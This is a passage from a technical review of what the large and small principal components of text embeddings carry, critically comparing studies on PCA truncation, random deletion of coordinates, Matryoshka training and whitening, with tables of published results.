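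With 8 or more dimensions, PCA did worse on classification than keeping the first coordinates. Its score levelled off at 85.4 and was no higher with 1,024 components. That is 1.7 points below the full embedding, while the first 1,024 coordinates scored 87.3. Tsukagoshi and Sasano suggest that PCA distorts geometric structure that matters for classification, but ordinary PCA only subtracts the mean and rotates the vectors, which leaves all distances unchanged until it drops components. Either dropping the 2,560 smallest components caused the 1.7-point loss, or the difference comes from how they fitted the projection or the classifier. Running the same classifier on all 3,584 components would help to distinguish these explanations, but the results don't include that test.

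### Intrinsic dimension and isotropy

To find out why tasks differ, Tsukagoshi and Sasano embedded 10,000 Wikipedia texts with each type of prompt and measured two properties of the result. One is intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary locally. It can be far lower than the number of coordinates, just as a coiled wire is one-dimensional although it winds through three dimensions. Their estimator, TwoNN, divides each text's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. On a surface with d dimensions the logarithm of this ratio averages 1/d, so a typical ratio is about 1.65 for two dimensions and 1.05 for 22. The other property is isotropy, or how evenly the variance spreads over all directions. They measured it with IsoScore, which is 1 for a perfectly even spread and close to 0 when a few directions dominate. The results for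 gte-Qwen2 were:

| Type of prompt | Intrinsic dimension | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 22.0 | 0.005 |
| Clustering | 10.8 | 0.006 |
| Retrieval, for queries | 31.9 | 0.078 |
| Retrieval, for passages | 35.9 | 0.081 |
| Similarity | 38.5 | 0.078 |

The texts were the same each time, so only the prompt changed how concentrated the variance was. A direction with low variance under a clustering prompt may have much more under a retrieval prompt. This is another reason to treat "low-variance" as a description of the sample rather than of the direction.

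Embeddings made with classification and clustering prompts varied in fewer directions, and those tasks also tolerated truncation best. Tsukagoshi and Sasano conclude that these embeddings are more redundant. That seems right in broad terms, but intrinsic dimension is a poor guide to how many components to keep. For retrieval it was between 32 and 36, yet 32 principal components scored only 45.5 out of a possible 69.2. A curved surface can have few dimensions locally but extend into hundreds of perpendicular directions, and a linear method like PCA needs all of them to cover it. Intrinsic dimension also doesn't rank the tasks correctly, since clustering had half the intrinsic dimension of classification but lost more from truncation.

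### Deleting half the coordinates at random

Even without instructions, embeddings can keep most of their performance after moderate cuts. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested six encoders on 14 retrieval and 12 classification datasets. They removed a random share of the coordinates, repeated this ten times with different selections, and also tried removing the last coordinates. Which coordinates they removed made little difference. With half the coordinates gone, the encoders kept 95 to 98 per cent of their classification scores. Five of the six also kept at least 94 per cent of their retrieval scores, while Contriever kept 87 per cent. E5-Mistral kept 90 per cent of its retrieval score even after losing the last 90 per cent of its coordinates.

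This result does not show that small principal components can be discarded, because the experiment deleted coordinates at random, which reduces large and small components by the same proportion. If half the coordinates are enough, the information must be redundant, available from many different subsets of them. The deleted coordinates need not have contained noise, just as the people left out of a smaller poll would not have answered at random.

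Comparing the two methods at the same length is more informative. If the smaller half of the components held only noise, then dropping it should do no more harm than dropping a random half of the coordinates, which removes some signal as well. Takeshita and colleagues fitted PCA on 20,000 sentences from a collection built for training models on logical inference, kept half of the components, and compared the scores with the average of their ten random deletions:

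| Encoder | Retrieval: random half | Retrieval: PCA half | Classification: random half | Classification: PCA half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 97.7% | 99.4% | 96.6% | 99.6% |
| Contriever | 87.3% | 77.3% | 95.4% | 98.5% |
| E5-large | 95.9% | 90.6% | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| E5-Mistral | 99.6% | 100.6% | 98.2% | 100.4% |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 94.6% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Sentence-T5 | 95.9% | 100.2% | 97.8% | 99.9% |

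PCA did better than deleting coordinates at random in ten of the twelve comparisons, and in nine of them it lost less than 1 per cent of the full score or gained a little. This is strong evidence that the lower-variance half of the components adds very little to average scores on most of these tasks. For Contriever and E5-large, however, dropping those components lowered retrieval scores more than random deletion did. One possible reason is that the sentences used to fit PCA differed from the documents the encoders had to retrieve. Scientific or financial passages may differ along directions in which everyday sentences hardly vary. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and PCA also subtracts the mean, which can change cosines by itself.

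Takeshita and colleagues then looked for the cause of the robustness to random deletion. They trained two models to place related texts close together and unrelated ones apart, saving copies during training. As one of the models, T5, trained, its embeddings spread more evenly over the space and its scores rose, but the share of the score it kept after half of each embedding was deleted hardly changed. The correlations between that share and three measures of how well the embeddings used the space were 0.36, −0.47 and 0.45, which the team considered too weak to explain the robustness. This fits poorly with the link Tsukagoshi and Sasano drew between isotropy and robustness. Tsukagoshi and Sasano changed the task along with the prompt, so the robustness they found may come partly from the tasks, since sorting reviews into positive and negative needs less precision than ranking similar documents.

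The team's explanation is that many coordinates do harm, so random deletion removes helpful and harmful coordinates together. When they removed one coordinate at a time, the score went up for 430 of the 1,024 coordinates of E5-large on classification and for 498 of the 768 of Contriever on retrieval. The changes were tiny, though, in the fourth decimal place of the score for E5-large, and if a coordinate makes almost no difference, chance alone will make many look harmful. Removing all the harmful coordinates of Sentence-T5 together did raise its retrieval score, which is better evidence, although part of the gain is luck if the same datasets were used to choose the coordinates and to test them. These are also coordinates rather than components, and the team found them scattered evenly through the embedding, so counting them doesn't show how many small components are harmful.

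In the same paper, Takeshita and colleagues removed half of the final internal vector of two language models, just before the models turn it into a choice of next word. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, Qwen 2.5 7B kept about 99 per cent of its accuracy and Llama 3.1 8B about 85 per cent. The losses were much larger on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems that need worked solutions with many steps. Llama fell from 76 per cent correct to about 1 per cent, and Qwen from 77 to between 1 and 5. Each word in a worked solution depends on the ones before it, so small errors can build up. On the reading test SQuAD v2, both models scored exactly 50.07 whichever half the team removed. This apparently robust result looks more like the lowest possible score than preserved skill.

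### Embeddings trained for truncation

Some models learn to put the most useful information in the first coordinates. Kusupati and colleagues introduced Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls, in *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (2022). It applies the training objective to several prefixes of the embedding as well as to the whole. With lengths of 64, 128, 256, 512 and 768, the first 64 coordinates contribute to all five terms of the objective and the last 256 to only one. Training therefore strongly favors early coordinates that are useful on their own.

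The order of the coordinates matters in Matryoshka models. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) compares the first coordinates of three such models with the same number of coordinates taken in shuffled order or from the end. At every length short of the full embedding, the first coordinates were better at giving texts neighbours from the same narrow category. Deleting the last coordinates of a Matryoshka model therefore removes less useful ones, while in an ordinary model it is close to random deletion. This is why Tsukagoshi and Sasano checked that random coordinates of ordinary models gave similar results to the first ones.

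Current evidence suggests that text embeddings are generally robust to moderate truncation, with or without the Matryoshka training that many newer encoders use. In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) trained five pairs of encoders that differed only in whether they used Matryoshka training. The ordinary encoder in each pair did better almost every time until about 80 per cent of the coordinates had been removed. Beyond that point, the Matryoshka encoder had a growing advantage. A comparison of eight published models also found little sign that Matryoshka training helped except with very heavy cuts, and then mostly in the smaller models. The five pairs were small and trained on a fairly old collection of sentence pairs, so larger models with modern training might differ.

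Matryoshka models also do better at very short lengths in other tests. SBERT's *Matryoshka Embeddings* documentation reports that a Matryoshka model kept 98.4 per cent of its performance when its embeddings were cut to 8.3 per cent of their length, while a standard model kept 96.5 per cent. The gap is much larger in *Comparing PCA and MRL for static models*, a blog post by stephantul about models that store one fixed vector for each word or word fragment. With 32 of 1,024 coordinates, the average retrieval score was 32.5 for the Matryoshka version and 25.9 for the ordinary one. At full length, the two scored 50.3 and 50.6.

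Takeshita and colleagues (2026) found that Matryoshka training greatly increased the variance of the early coordinates in their trained encoders. Variance and usefulness are correlated here because the training objective, unlike PCA's, pushed useful information into those coordinates.

### When dropping components improves retrieval

If small components are mostly noise, removing them should sometimes raise scores, and *More Than Efficiency* (Zuo and Khashabi, 2026) reports that it often does. Zuo and Khashabi reasoned that embeddings from an encoder trained on general text vary in many ways irrelevant to a specialised field. PCA fitted on texts from that field should therefore put the relevant variation in the large components and irrelevant variation or noise in the small ones. They fitted PCA on the queries alone and kept 90 per cent of the components. Across nine encoders and 14 datasets,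 nDCG@10 rose in 95 of the 126 combinations (75.4 per cent).

The size of the change depended heavily on the dataset. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, all nine encoders improved, by between 1.6 and 41.5 per cent. On FeedbackQA, seven of the nine got worse, though none by more than 4 per cent. On Apps, a programming dataset, six got worse, and the changes ranged from −16 to +18 per cent. The largest gains came on SpartQA, a test of spatial reasoning, where one encoder's score rose by 1,955 per cent. Since nDCG cannot exceed 1, that encoder must have started below 0.05, and the size of the percentage reflects this low starting score more than the effect of PCA.

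Zuo and Khashabi also fitted PCA on queries and documents together, again keeping 90 per cent of the components. This time only 56.3 per cent of combinations improved. On Apps, one encoder that had lost 16 per cent with the first method now lost 53 per cent. On GerDa, another dataset, the encoder SFR went from a gain of 8 per cent to a loss of 13 per cent. Only the sample used to compute the mean and rank the components had changed. They attribute this to documents also varying in broad topic and style, which can push the distinctions that matter for search further down the ranking.

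These effects are large for a step that drops only the smallest tenth of the components, and some of the gains and losses could come from subtracting the mean instead. Zuo and Khashabi subtract the mean from every query and document before projecting, while their baseline uses the raw embeddings. Subtracting the mean changes cosine similarities even if every component stays. For example, if all embeddings share a large common part, their cosines all start out close to 1, and removing that part can reorder the results.

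The blog post on static models gives some support to this possibility. In it, stephantul recalls that PCA improved an earlier type of model even when it kept every component. A rotation leaves all cosines unchanged, so the improvement most likely came from subtracting the mean. In the two newly trained models, where the average cosine was already close to zero, PCA changed no score by more than about 0.4 points. A fair test of whether the small components harm retrieval would compare truncated embeddings with centred, full-length ones. Zuo and Khashabi's results show that fitting PCA on queries is often useful in a new field, but are weaker evidence that the dropped components are noise.

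### Which texts lose their neighbours

All the results so far are averages over datasets. An average fall of 0.1 in nDCG@10 could mean that every query scored slightly lower, or that one query in ten fell from a perfect score to zero. The difference matters to someone who relies on embeddings to find a particular kind of text.

*Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation* (Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan, 2026) measures the loss for each text separately. It tests neighbour retention on 872 sentences from film reviews, with PCA fitted on 8,000 others from the same collection. It tests retrieval on SciFact, which has 300 scientific claims as queries and 5,183 documents, with PCA fitted on the documents. The encoder, MiniLM, produces 384 coordinates.

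| Components kept | Neighbour retention, film reviews | Change in nDCG@10, SciFact | Change in recall@10, SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.720 | | |
| 128 | 0.626 | −0.034 | −0.026 |
| 64 | 0.506 | −0.105 | −0.092 |
| 32 | 0.383 | −0.192 | −0.186 |

Even when two thirds of the components were kept, a sentence lost almost three of its ten nearest neighbours on average. Retrieval scores were much less sensitive. With 128 components, 22 per cent of the documents nearest to a SciFact query changed, but nDCG@10 fell by only 0.034, presumably because most of the documents that swapped places were irrelevant to the query. Truncation affected a linear sentiment probe even less, changing its prediction for at most about 7 per cent of the film-review sentences.

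Retention also varied widely between items. For three older types of word embedding cut from 200 to 32 components, average retention was between 0.26 and 0.48, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Loganathan and colleagues therefore looked for properties of an item's full embedding that predict how much it will lose when compressed.

One of these is retained energy, the share of a centred vector's squared length that lies in the kept components. If two texts have retained energies e and f, the cosine between their centred vectors splits exactly into two parts:

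cos = √(ef) · cos(kept) + √((1 − e)(1 − f)) · cos(dropped)

When two texts both have a retained energy of 0.95, the dropped part has a weight of only 0.05 in their similarity and can hardly affect the ranking of neighbours. If both retained energies are 0.5, truncation removes half of the weight. The sample's explained variance can be high in both cases because it is an average over texts, weighted towards those with long vectors, so a few texts with low retained energy barely affect it.

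The other main predictor is neighbourhood contrast, which is a text's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours minus its average similarity to those ranked 11 to 30. Moderate changes in the cosines will leave the ten nearest in place if they are clearly closer than the next twenty, but will reorder the neighbours if all thirty are almost equally close.

Higher contrast and higher energy were each associated with higher retention in all eight combinations of embedding and truncation method that Loganathan and colleagues tested. They used partial correlations, which measure how strongly two quantities are related after adjusting for others. On MiniLM, the partial correlation with retention was 0.26 for contrast and 0.22 for energy. Across all eight combinations, the values ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 for contrast and from 0.08 to 0.57 for energy, and most were modest. A partial correlation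 of 0.26 accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation that the other predictors leave unexplained, which is too little to predict with confidence which sentence will lose its neighbours.

A simpler measure is density, a text's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours. Texts in dense regions kept more of their neighbours, with a partial correlation of 0.42 on MiniLM after adjusting for word frequency. The correlation fell to 0.07 when Loganathan and colleagues also adjusted for energy, contrast and the other predictors. Density seems to matter mostly because texts in dense regions also tend to have high energy and contrast.

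The texts most at risk from compression are those whose embeddings point away from the main directions of variation in the sample, and those without a clearly separate group of neighbours. Unusual texts are more likely to be at risk than typical ones, though the study did not examine what the vulnerable texts were about.

Some of this vulnerability is not specific to PCA. As a control, Loganathan and colleagues disturbed the embeddings with random noise of matched severity. Density still predicted retention, but the partial correlation fell from 0.416 to 0.282. A text with a fragile neighbourhood will therefore lose neighbours under almost any disturbance, and PCA truncation may do some further damage. The result also depends on how the loss is measured. When they scored how far neighbours moved in the ranking instead of whether they stayed in the top ten, the correlation with density was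 only 0.186. When they scored how well distances were preserved, the correlation disappeared.

On SciFact, which has human relevance labels, the average score fell at every length. Truncation could in principle change a text's neighbours without losing meaning, by replacing irrelevant ones with better ones, but the lower averages rule this out as a general explanation for SciFact. Queries in dense regions lost less. The partial correlation between density and the change in nDCG@10 was 0.25 with 32 components, 0.14 with 64, and 0.10 with 128, the last of which was too small to distinguish from zero.

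A second dataset did not confirm the pattern. On NFCorpus, a collection of medical documents with 323 queries, the partial correlation with 32 components was −0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.07. One possible reason is that query densities varied much less on NFCorpus, with a standard deviation of 0.03 compared with 0.09 on SciFact, which left little variation to predict from. Loganathan and colleagues tested this by restricting SciFact to queries of similar density. The correlation shrank from 0.25 to 0.06 in the narrowest band, but the estimates were too uncertain to show whether this explanation was right. They also used a different encoder for NFCorpus, so either the data or the encoder could explain the difference.

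Vulnerable texts may be partly predictable, but giving them longer embeddings did not improve results in Loganathan and colleagues' experiments. On SciFact, they used 128 components for queries in sparse regions and 32 for the rest, an average of 80. nDCG@10 was 0.062 lower than with 80 components for every query. The first few dozen components add the most to the score, so queries cut to 32 lose more than the others gain from having 128. The other schemes they tried, on word embeddings, also did no better than a uniform length.

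### Measuring the best number of components

The useful length depends on the task, so the most reliable way to choose it is to try several lengths on that task. Blier-Wong and Kusmenko (2026) do this for French car insurance in *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*. They turn each policyholder's record into a short description, embed it, reduce the embedding to K principal components, and use these in a regression to predict how often the person will make a claim. They treat K as a tuning parameter instead of fixing it by a variance threshold. Their embedding-based model beat the standard actuarial regression especially when data were scarce. With more data, which model did better depended on the embedding model and the number of dimensions. In regression theory, each extra component adds about σ²/n to the squared error, which suggests that the best K should generally grow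 with the number of policies.

*Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) describes a Matryoshka encoder that finds program code for 1C:Enterprise, a business-software platform, from descriptions in ordinary language. It reports scores for a full range of embedding lengths. Matryoshka embeddings are shortened by keeping only the first coordinates, rather than by selecting principal components.

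| Coordinates kept | nDCG@10 | Share of the full score |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.599 | 100% |
| 512 | 0.600 | 100% |
| 384 | 0.600 | 100% |
| 256 | 0.598 | 99.9% |
| 128 | 0.584 | 97.5% |
| 64 | 0.560 | 93.5% |
| 32 | 0.503 | 83.9% |

Scores were highest at 384 and 512 coordinates, but the margin of 0.001 over the full embedding is too small to show that the remaining coordinates were harmful. Scores were essentially flat between 256 and 768 coordinates, so storage space is the natural basis for choosing, and 256 coordinates need a third of the space of 768. With PCA on gte-Qwen2, the best length differed by task. Similarity scores peaked at 512 components, clustering was almost flat from 64 upwards, and retrieval was still improving at 1,024. Choosing 64 components because clustering was unaffected would have lowered the same model's retrieval score by 13 points.

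## What the large and small components each carry

If embeddings still score well on a task after truncation removes their small components, the task doesn't need those components. The small components may still carry information relevant to the task, because the large components could carry the same information. Testing the small components on their own helps to show whether they do.

### Word embeddings rebuilt from a third of their components

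Raunak, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, ran such a test on three sets of word embeddings, GloVe, word2vec and fastText, each with 300 coordinates. They applied PCA to each set and built three shorter versions of it, from the 100 largest components, the middle 100 and the smallest 100. They represented a sentence by the average of its words' vectors and trained a classifier, usually a logistic regression, on nine tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones and sorting questions by the kind of answer they call for. Averaged over the nine tasks, the results were:

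| | Top 100 | Middle 100 | Bottom 100 | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, share of variance | 52.9% | 37.1% | 10.0% | 100% |
| GloVe, accuracy | 70.6% | 71.2% | 68.0% | 74.2% |
| word2vec, share of variance | 62.8% | 22.1% | 15.1% | 100% |
| word2vec, accuracy | 73.3% | 70.1% | 71.0% | 76.9% |
| fastText, share of variance | 74.5% | 16.2% | 9.3% | 100% |
| fastText, accuracy | 70.2% | 67.1% | 65.9% | 70.1% |

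The top 100 components of GloVe have over five times the variance of the bottom 100, but their average accuracy is only 2.6 points higher. Across the 27 combinations of embedding and task, the middle components beat the top ones in six, the bottom beat the middle in six, and the bottom beat the top in two.

A control with random word vectors averaged 66.1 per cent, so accuracies close to 70 per cent are only a modest improvement. The control presumably scored this well because a classifier can learn which words go with which label even if their vectors mean nothing. The bottom components beat it in 20 of the 27 cases. On film reviews they scored 67.6 per cent with GloVe, 71.4 with word2vec and 66.5 with fastText, compared with 61.7 for random vectors, so they carry some information about sentiment. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, random vectors did better than the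 bottom components of all three embeddings. The fastText results deserve less weight because the paper gives two different accuracies for the full fastText vectors on film reviews, 67.9 and 74.2 per cent.

When Raunak and colleagues added GloVe's components from largest to smallest, accuracy levelled off after about 200. They interpreted this as redundancy rather than noise, and the results for the bottom 100 support that reading. Those components give some accuracy on their own but add little to the first 200. The redundancy was only partial, though, since reducing word2vec to 200 dimensions lowered its accuracy in classifying question types from 83.0 to 77.6 per cent.

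These experiments are a fairly mild test of low-variance directions. The top third of the components had between four and eight times the variance of the bottom third, whereas the early components in *CART* had about 26 times the variance of the late ones. In the three word embeddings, variance declines slowly enough that even the bottom third of the components holds a tenth of the total variance.

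### Syntax in single components

Raunak and colleagues suggested that the smaller components did so well because syntactic information might be spread over the components regardless of their variance. They tested this on GloVe one component at a time. They replaced each word's vector with its score on that component and represented each sentence by the average of its words' scores. A classifier then tried to predict from this average either the depth of the sentence's syntactic tree (eight classes) or the sequence of phrases at the top of the tree, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase (20 classes).

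| | Random guessing | One component, mean ± standard deviation | All 300 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree depth | 12.5% | 18.4 ± 0.6% | 37% |
| Top phrases | 5.0% | 6.7 ± 0.7% | 68% |

Accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with rank. The best single component on each task came from the bottom 100, but this means little by itself, since that group contains a third of all components and the differences between components were small. The margin over guessing may also be smaller than it appears, because always choosing the most common class beats 12.5 per cent if the eight classes are unequal in size.

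The groups of 100 give stronger evidence. For all three embeddings and both properties, the bottom 100 components came within 1.3 points of the top 100 or beat them, in one case by 6.1 points. In these embeddings, a component's variance has almost no relation to how much it helps to predict syntax. This result covers only a limited kind of syntax, because averaging word vectors discards word order and the classifier could use only indirect cues, such as the number of conjunctions or prepositions in a sentence.

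Raunak and colleagues also used old, static embeddings (GloVe, word2vec and fastText), which give each word one fixed vector, and left contextual models such as BERT to future work. The later studies below include contextual models and modern sentence encoders, but they remove or reweight components instead of testing the smallest ones alone.

### What the largest components carry

If small components can be informative, large ones can also be a nuisance. In 2017, Mu and Viswanath, in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed removing the largest components from word embeddings and keeping the rest. Their procedure has three steps:

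1. Subtract the mean of all word vectors from each vector.
2. Run PCA on the results to find the principal components u₁, u₂ and so on.
3. From each centred vector v, subtract its part along the first D components, giving v − (u₁·v)u₁ − … − (u_D·v)u_D.

"All-but-the-Top" removes the top D principal components from word embeddings. It suggests setting D to about a hundredth of the number of dimensions, and uses three for word2vec and two for GloVe. The paper points out that removing the strongest directions reverses the usual practice of denoising by dropping the weakest ones.

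Word vectors share a large common part, and their mean was between about a sixth and a half as long as a typical vector. The first two components largely reflected word frequency, so two common words could have similar vectors even if their meanings differed. Removing the mean and these components improved the match with human ratings of word similarity in 13 of 14 comparisons. For GloVe on a set of rare words, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.52. Across 21 sentence-similarity datasets, the average improvement was 4 per cent.

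The benefit doesn't extend to every task. Raunak and colleagues removed the first five components of all three embeddings and repeated the nine classification tasks. Accuracy fell in 14 of 27 cases, rose in 11 and stayed the same in two, and most changes were smaller than a point. The effect on classification was therefore roughly neutral, although the researchers call the procedure counter-productive. Removing components did clearer harm in translation. The researchers used fastText vectors as the starting point for systems that translate Galician into English, and measured quality by BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. Removing the first component lowered BLEU from 15.9 to 14.8, and removing four lowered it to 13.2. Scores for Azerbaijani and Belarusian also fell with each component removed.

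The properties in a model's largest components depend on the task it was trained for. Musil (2019), in *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA*, compared Czech word embeddings from word2vec, from translation models and from a model trained to judge the sentiment of film comments. In the sentiment model, PC1 ran from negative words to positive ones and PC2 reflected their intensity, while no component correlated above 0.07 with any part of speech. In one translation model, PC1 separated verbs from nouns. In word2vec, the first two components did not separate them, and part of speech appeared in components three to five. Yet a small neural network could predict part of speech from word2vec with 95 per cent accuracy, about as well as from the translation models. A property's rank can therefore differ a lot between models even when a classifier recovers it about equally well from each.

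### Language identity in PC1 and PC2

Embeddings that cover two languages are one of the clearest cases in which the largest components carry nuisance variation. In *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025) wanted sentence embeddings that are practical to compute without a graphics processor. For each word, they ran 100 sentences containing it through a modern sentence encoder, averaged the vectors at the word's position, and stored the result as the word's fixed embedding. A sentence's embedding is then the average of its words' embeddings. They fitted PCA on 100,000 sentences from each language, dropped the first seven components and kept the next 256.

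For English and Japanese, a plot of PC1 against PC2 separates the words almost entirely by language. English paired with Chinese or German gave the same pattern. This is a serious problem for finding translations, because a Japanese sentence will tend to be closer to unrelated Japanese sentences than to its English equivalent. Before any further training of the embeddings, removing the leading components had a large effect on how well they matched sentences with their translations:

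| Score for finding translations (F1) | Leading components kept | Leading components removed |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 49.6 | 93.8 |
| English–Chinese | 39.2 | 88.6 |
| English–Japanese | 33.2 | 74.6 |

Language ranks so high partly because the sample had equal numbers of sentences in the two languages, and a difference between two groups adds the most variance when the groups are equal in size. If only one sentence in a hundred had been Japanese, the difference between the languages would have added about 1/25 as much variance and might have ranked much lower.

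With English alone, removing the leading components helped far less, raising the average score on a broad benchmark from 48.8 to 49.9. The first two components of the English embeddings seem to reflect style. Wada and colleagues compared them with human ratings of the formality of 960 emails and found correlations of −0.63 for PC1 and 0.37 for PC2. Formality gets in the way when searching for sentences with the same meaning, but it is needed for sorting emails by tone. Wada and colleagues also report that removing these components often harms classification.

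### Measuring similarity after removing the top component

A dominant component can also distort measures of a compressed embedding's quality. *Do We Really Need All Those Dimensions?* (Inkiriwang, Bölücü and colleagues, 2025) looks for measures that predict how well compressed embeddings will do on retrieval, similarity, clustering and classification without running those tasks. One existing measure, the eigenspace overlap score, compares the main directions of variation across texts in the original and compressed embeddings. It equals 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. Inkiriwang and colleagues propose a variant, EOSk, that first removes the top k components from both sets of embeddings. They set k to 1 because a single component dominated the embeddings of BERT and E5, a newer encoder.

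These are the rank correlations between each measure and task performance, across many compression methods and 21 datasets:

| Embedding | Measure | Classification | Clustering | Retrieval | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Explained variance | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| | Overlap | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| | Overlap without PC1 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| BERT | Explained variance | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
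| | Overlap | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| | Overlap without PC1 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| E5 | Explained variance | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| | Overlap | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| | Overlap without PC1 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

Removing PC1 made the overlap a better guide for BERT and E5 on every task, but a worse one for GloVe. Explained variance was a weak guide nearly everywhere, which is a problem for the common practice of choosing the number of components by a variance threshold. Inkiriwang and colleagues conclude that much of the useful information in BERT and E5 lies outside the dominant component. That conclusion is fair, but PC2 and PC3 also lie outside the dominant component, so we can infer little from it about the smallest components.

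### Whitening

Deleting a few leading components is an abrupt way to reduce their influence. Whitening rescales all components instead. Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, start from the mean μ of a set of sentence embeddings and their covariance matrix Σ = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are the principal components, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues. Each embedding x, written as a row, then becomes

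x̃ = (x − μ) U Λ^(−1/2)

Multiplying by U turns the centred embedding into its principal component scores. Multiplying by Λ^(−1/2) then divides each score by its standard deviation, so every component has variance one. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) uses the same formula.

In the four invented texts, the scores of text A change from (4.24, 1.41) to (1, 1), and those of text B from (4.24, −1.41) to (1, −1). Topic and tone now have equal weight in the cosine. It falls from 0.8 to 0 for texts A and B, which share a topic but differ in tone, and rises from −0.8 to 0 for texts A and C, which share a tone but differ in topic.

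Su and colleagues tested whitening on seven semantic textual similarity benchmarks. For the smaller version of BERT, fitting the whitening to each benchmark's own sentences raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 63.7 to 69.2 (out of 100). Keeping only the first 256 of the 768 whitened components raised it slightly further, to 69.9. The method thus enlarges small components and discards the smallest ones. More recently, *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) applies it to choosing training examples for language models.

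Whitening gives every component the same variance, so components 257 to 768 then supply two thirds of the average squared length. Dropping them in the second step is therefore a much bigger change than it would have been before whitening. Su and colleagues justify this step by arguing that a component with a small eigenvalue is nearly constant and therefore insignificant, but after whitening that component varies as much as the others.

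Su and colleagues tried this on two sizes of BERT, with and without additional training on sentence pairs. When they fitted the whitening to the benchmark sentences, dropping the smallest components improved 27 of 28 scores. When they fitted it to a much larger collection of sentence pairs, only 19 of 28 improved. Sampling noise would produce this pattern, because dividing by small eigenvalues enlarges chance variation more when the sample is small. But the two collections also contained different kinds of text, so sample size may not be the whole explanation.

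The best number of components also varied widely. For the smaller BERT with whitening fitted to the separate collection, it was 109 on one benchmark and 759 on another. The exact values are unreliable because Su and colleagues chose them using the benchmark scores themselves, but in the second case even the smallest components evidently did little harm at full weight.

Together, these results suggest that many components below the very top carry information about similarity that plain cosine underweights, and that the smallest ones shouldn't be weighted equally with the rest. They don't show that the smallest ones are noise. If components 257 to 768 had nothing to do with how similar two sentences are, their contribution to the whitened cosine would be random, with a standard deviation of about (2/3)/√512, or 0.03. Assuming the cosine over the kept components has a standard deviation of 0.3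 across sentence pairs, this noise would lower the correlation with human ratings by roughly 3 points. The actual difference was 0.7 points. This estimate is rough because the paper doesn't give the spread of the cosines, but it suggests that the discarded components also carried some information about similarity.

### Why whitening can hurt classification

Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, tested whitened embeddings from eight models on seven classification datasets. Accuracy fell in 55 of the 56 combinations. The average losses were:

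| Model | Coordinates | Original accuracy | Whitened accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 768 | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| SBERT | 768 | 81.7% | 77.6% |
| OpenAI embedding model | 1,536 | 84.5% | 77.3% |
| AnglE-LLaMA | 4,096 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| LLaMA | 4,096 | 81.5% | 66.2% |

Whitening loses no information as long as no eigenvalue is zero, because a linear classifier could undo it by rescaling its weights. Any harm to accuracy must therefore come from how the classifier learns. Many training methods, including those that stop early, favour large components much as ridge regression does, and whitening removes that bias. If accuracy then falls, the bias was probably useful, which fits the statistical result that larger components tend to be better predictors.

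Sampling noise adds to the damage, and it adds more when the embeddings have more coordinates. The film-review dataset has 10,664 texts. If the true variances were all equal, the smallest of BERT's 768 sample eigenvalues would be about half the true value, and the smallest of LLaMA's 4,096 would be about a seventh. On this dataset, whitening lowered BERT's score by 2 points and LLaMA's by 11.

The customer-review dataset has only 3,777 texts, fewer than the number of coordinates in a LLaMA embedding. At least 320 directions therefore have no variance in the sample, and whitening has to divide by zero or by a rounding error. In the remaining directions, whitening fitted to all the texts puts every text at the same distance from every other, which erases the similarities a classifier needs to generalise. LLaMA's accuracy fell from 90.4 to 60.8 per cent after whitening. These losses are good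 evidence against whitening with too little data, but they don't show that LLaMA's small components would be useless in a sample large enough to estimate them.

On sentence similarity, Forooghi and colleagues found that whitening helped the original BERT and LLaMA but generally not models with additional training for sentence embeddings. For retrieval, however, *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval* (2022) reports that whitening improved document ranking in two BERT-based models already trained for search, raising the score by 23.3 per cent in one comparison.

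### Negation, swapped roles and numbers

Small components might matter most for distinguishing texts that differ by only a few words, such as "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe", "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", or "a dose of 5 milligrams" and "a dose of 50 milligrams". Embedding models may give such pairs very similar vectors, but this similarity does not show that the difference lies in the low-variance components.

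A change in meaning that barely affects the cosine between two sentences can still be in one of the largest components. Suppose that embeddings have length one, that two random sentences have an average cosine of 0.2, and that a sentence and its negation have a cosine of 0.95. The squared distance between two embeddings is 2(1 − cosine), which is 1.6 for the random pair and 0.1 for the negated pair, so a search engine would treat the negated pair as near-duplicates. The total variance is half the average squared distance, or 0.8. If negation always moves a sentence by the same vector and half the sentences are negated, it adds 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 to the variance along that vector. This is 3 per cent of the total, more than twice the average for the first 25 components in *CART*, so negation would be in one of the largest components.

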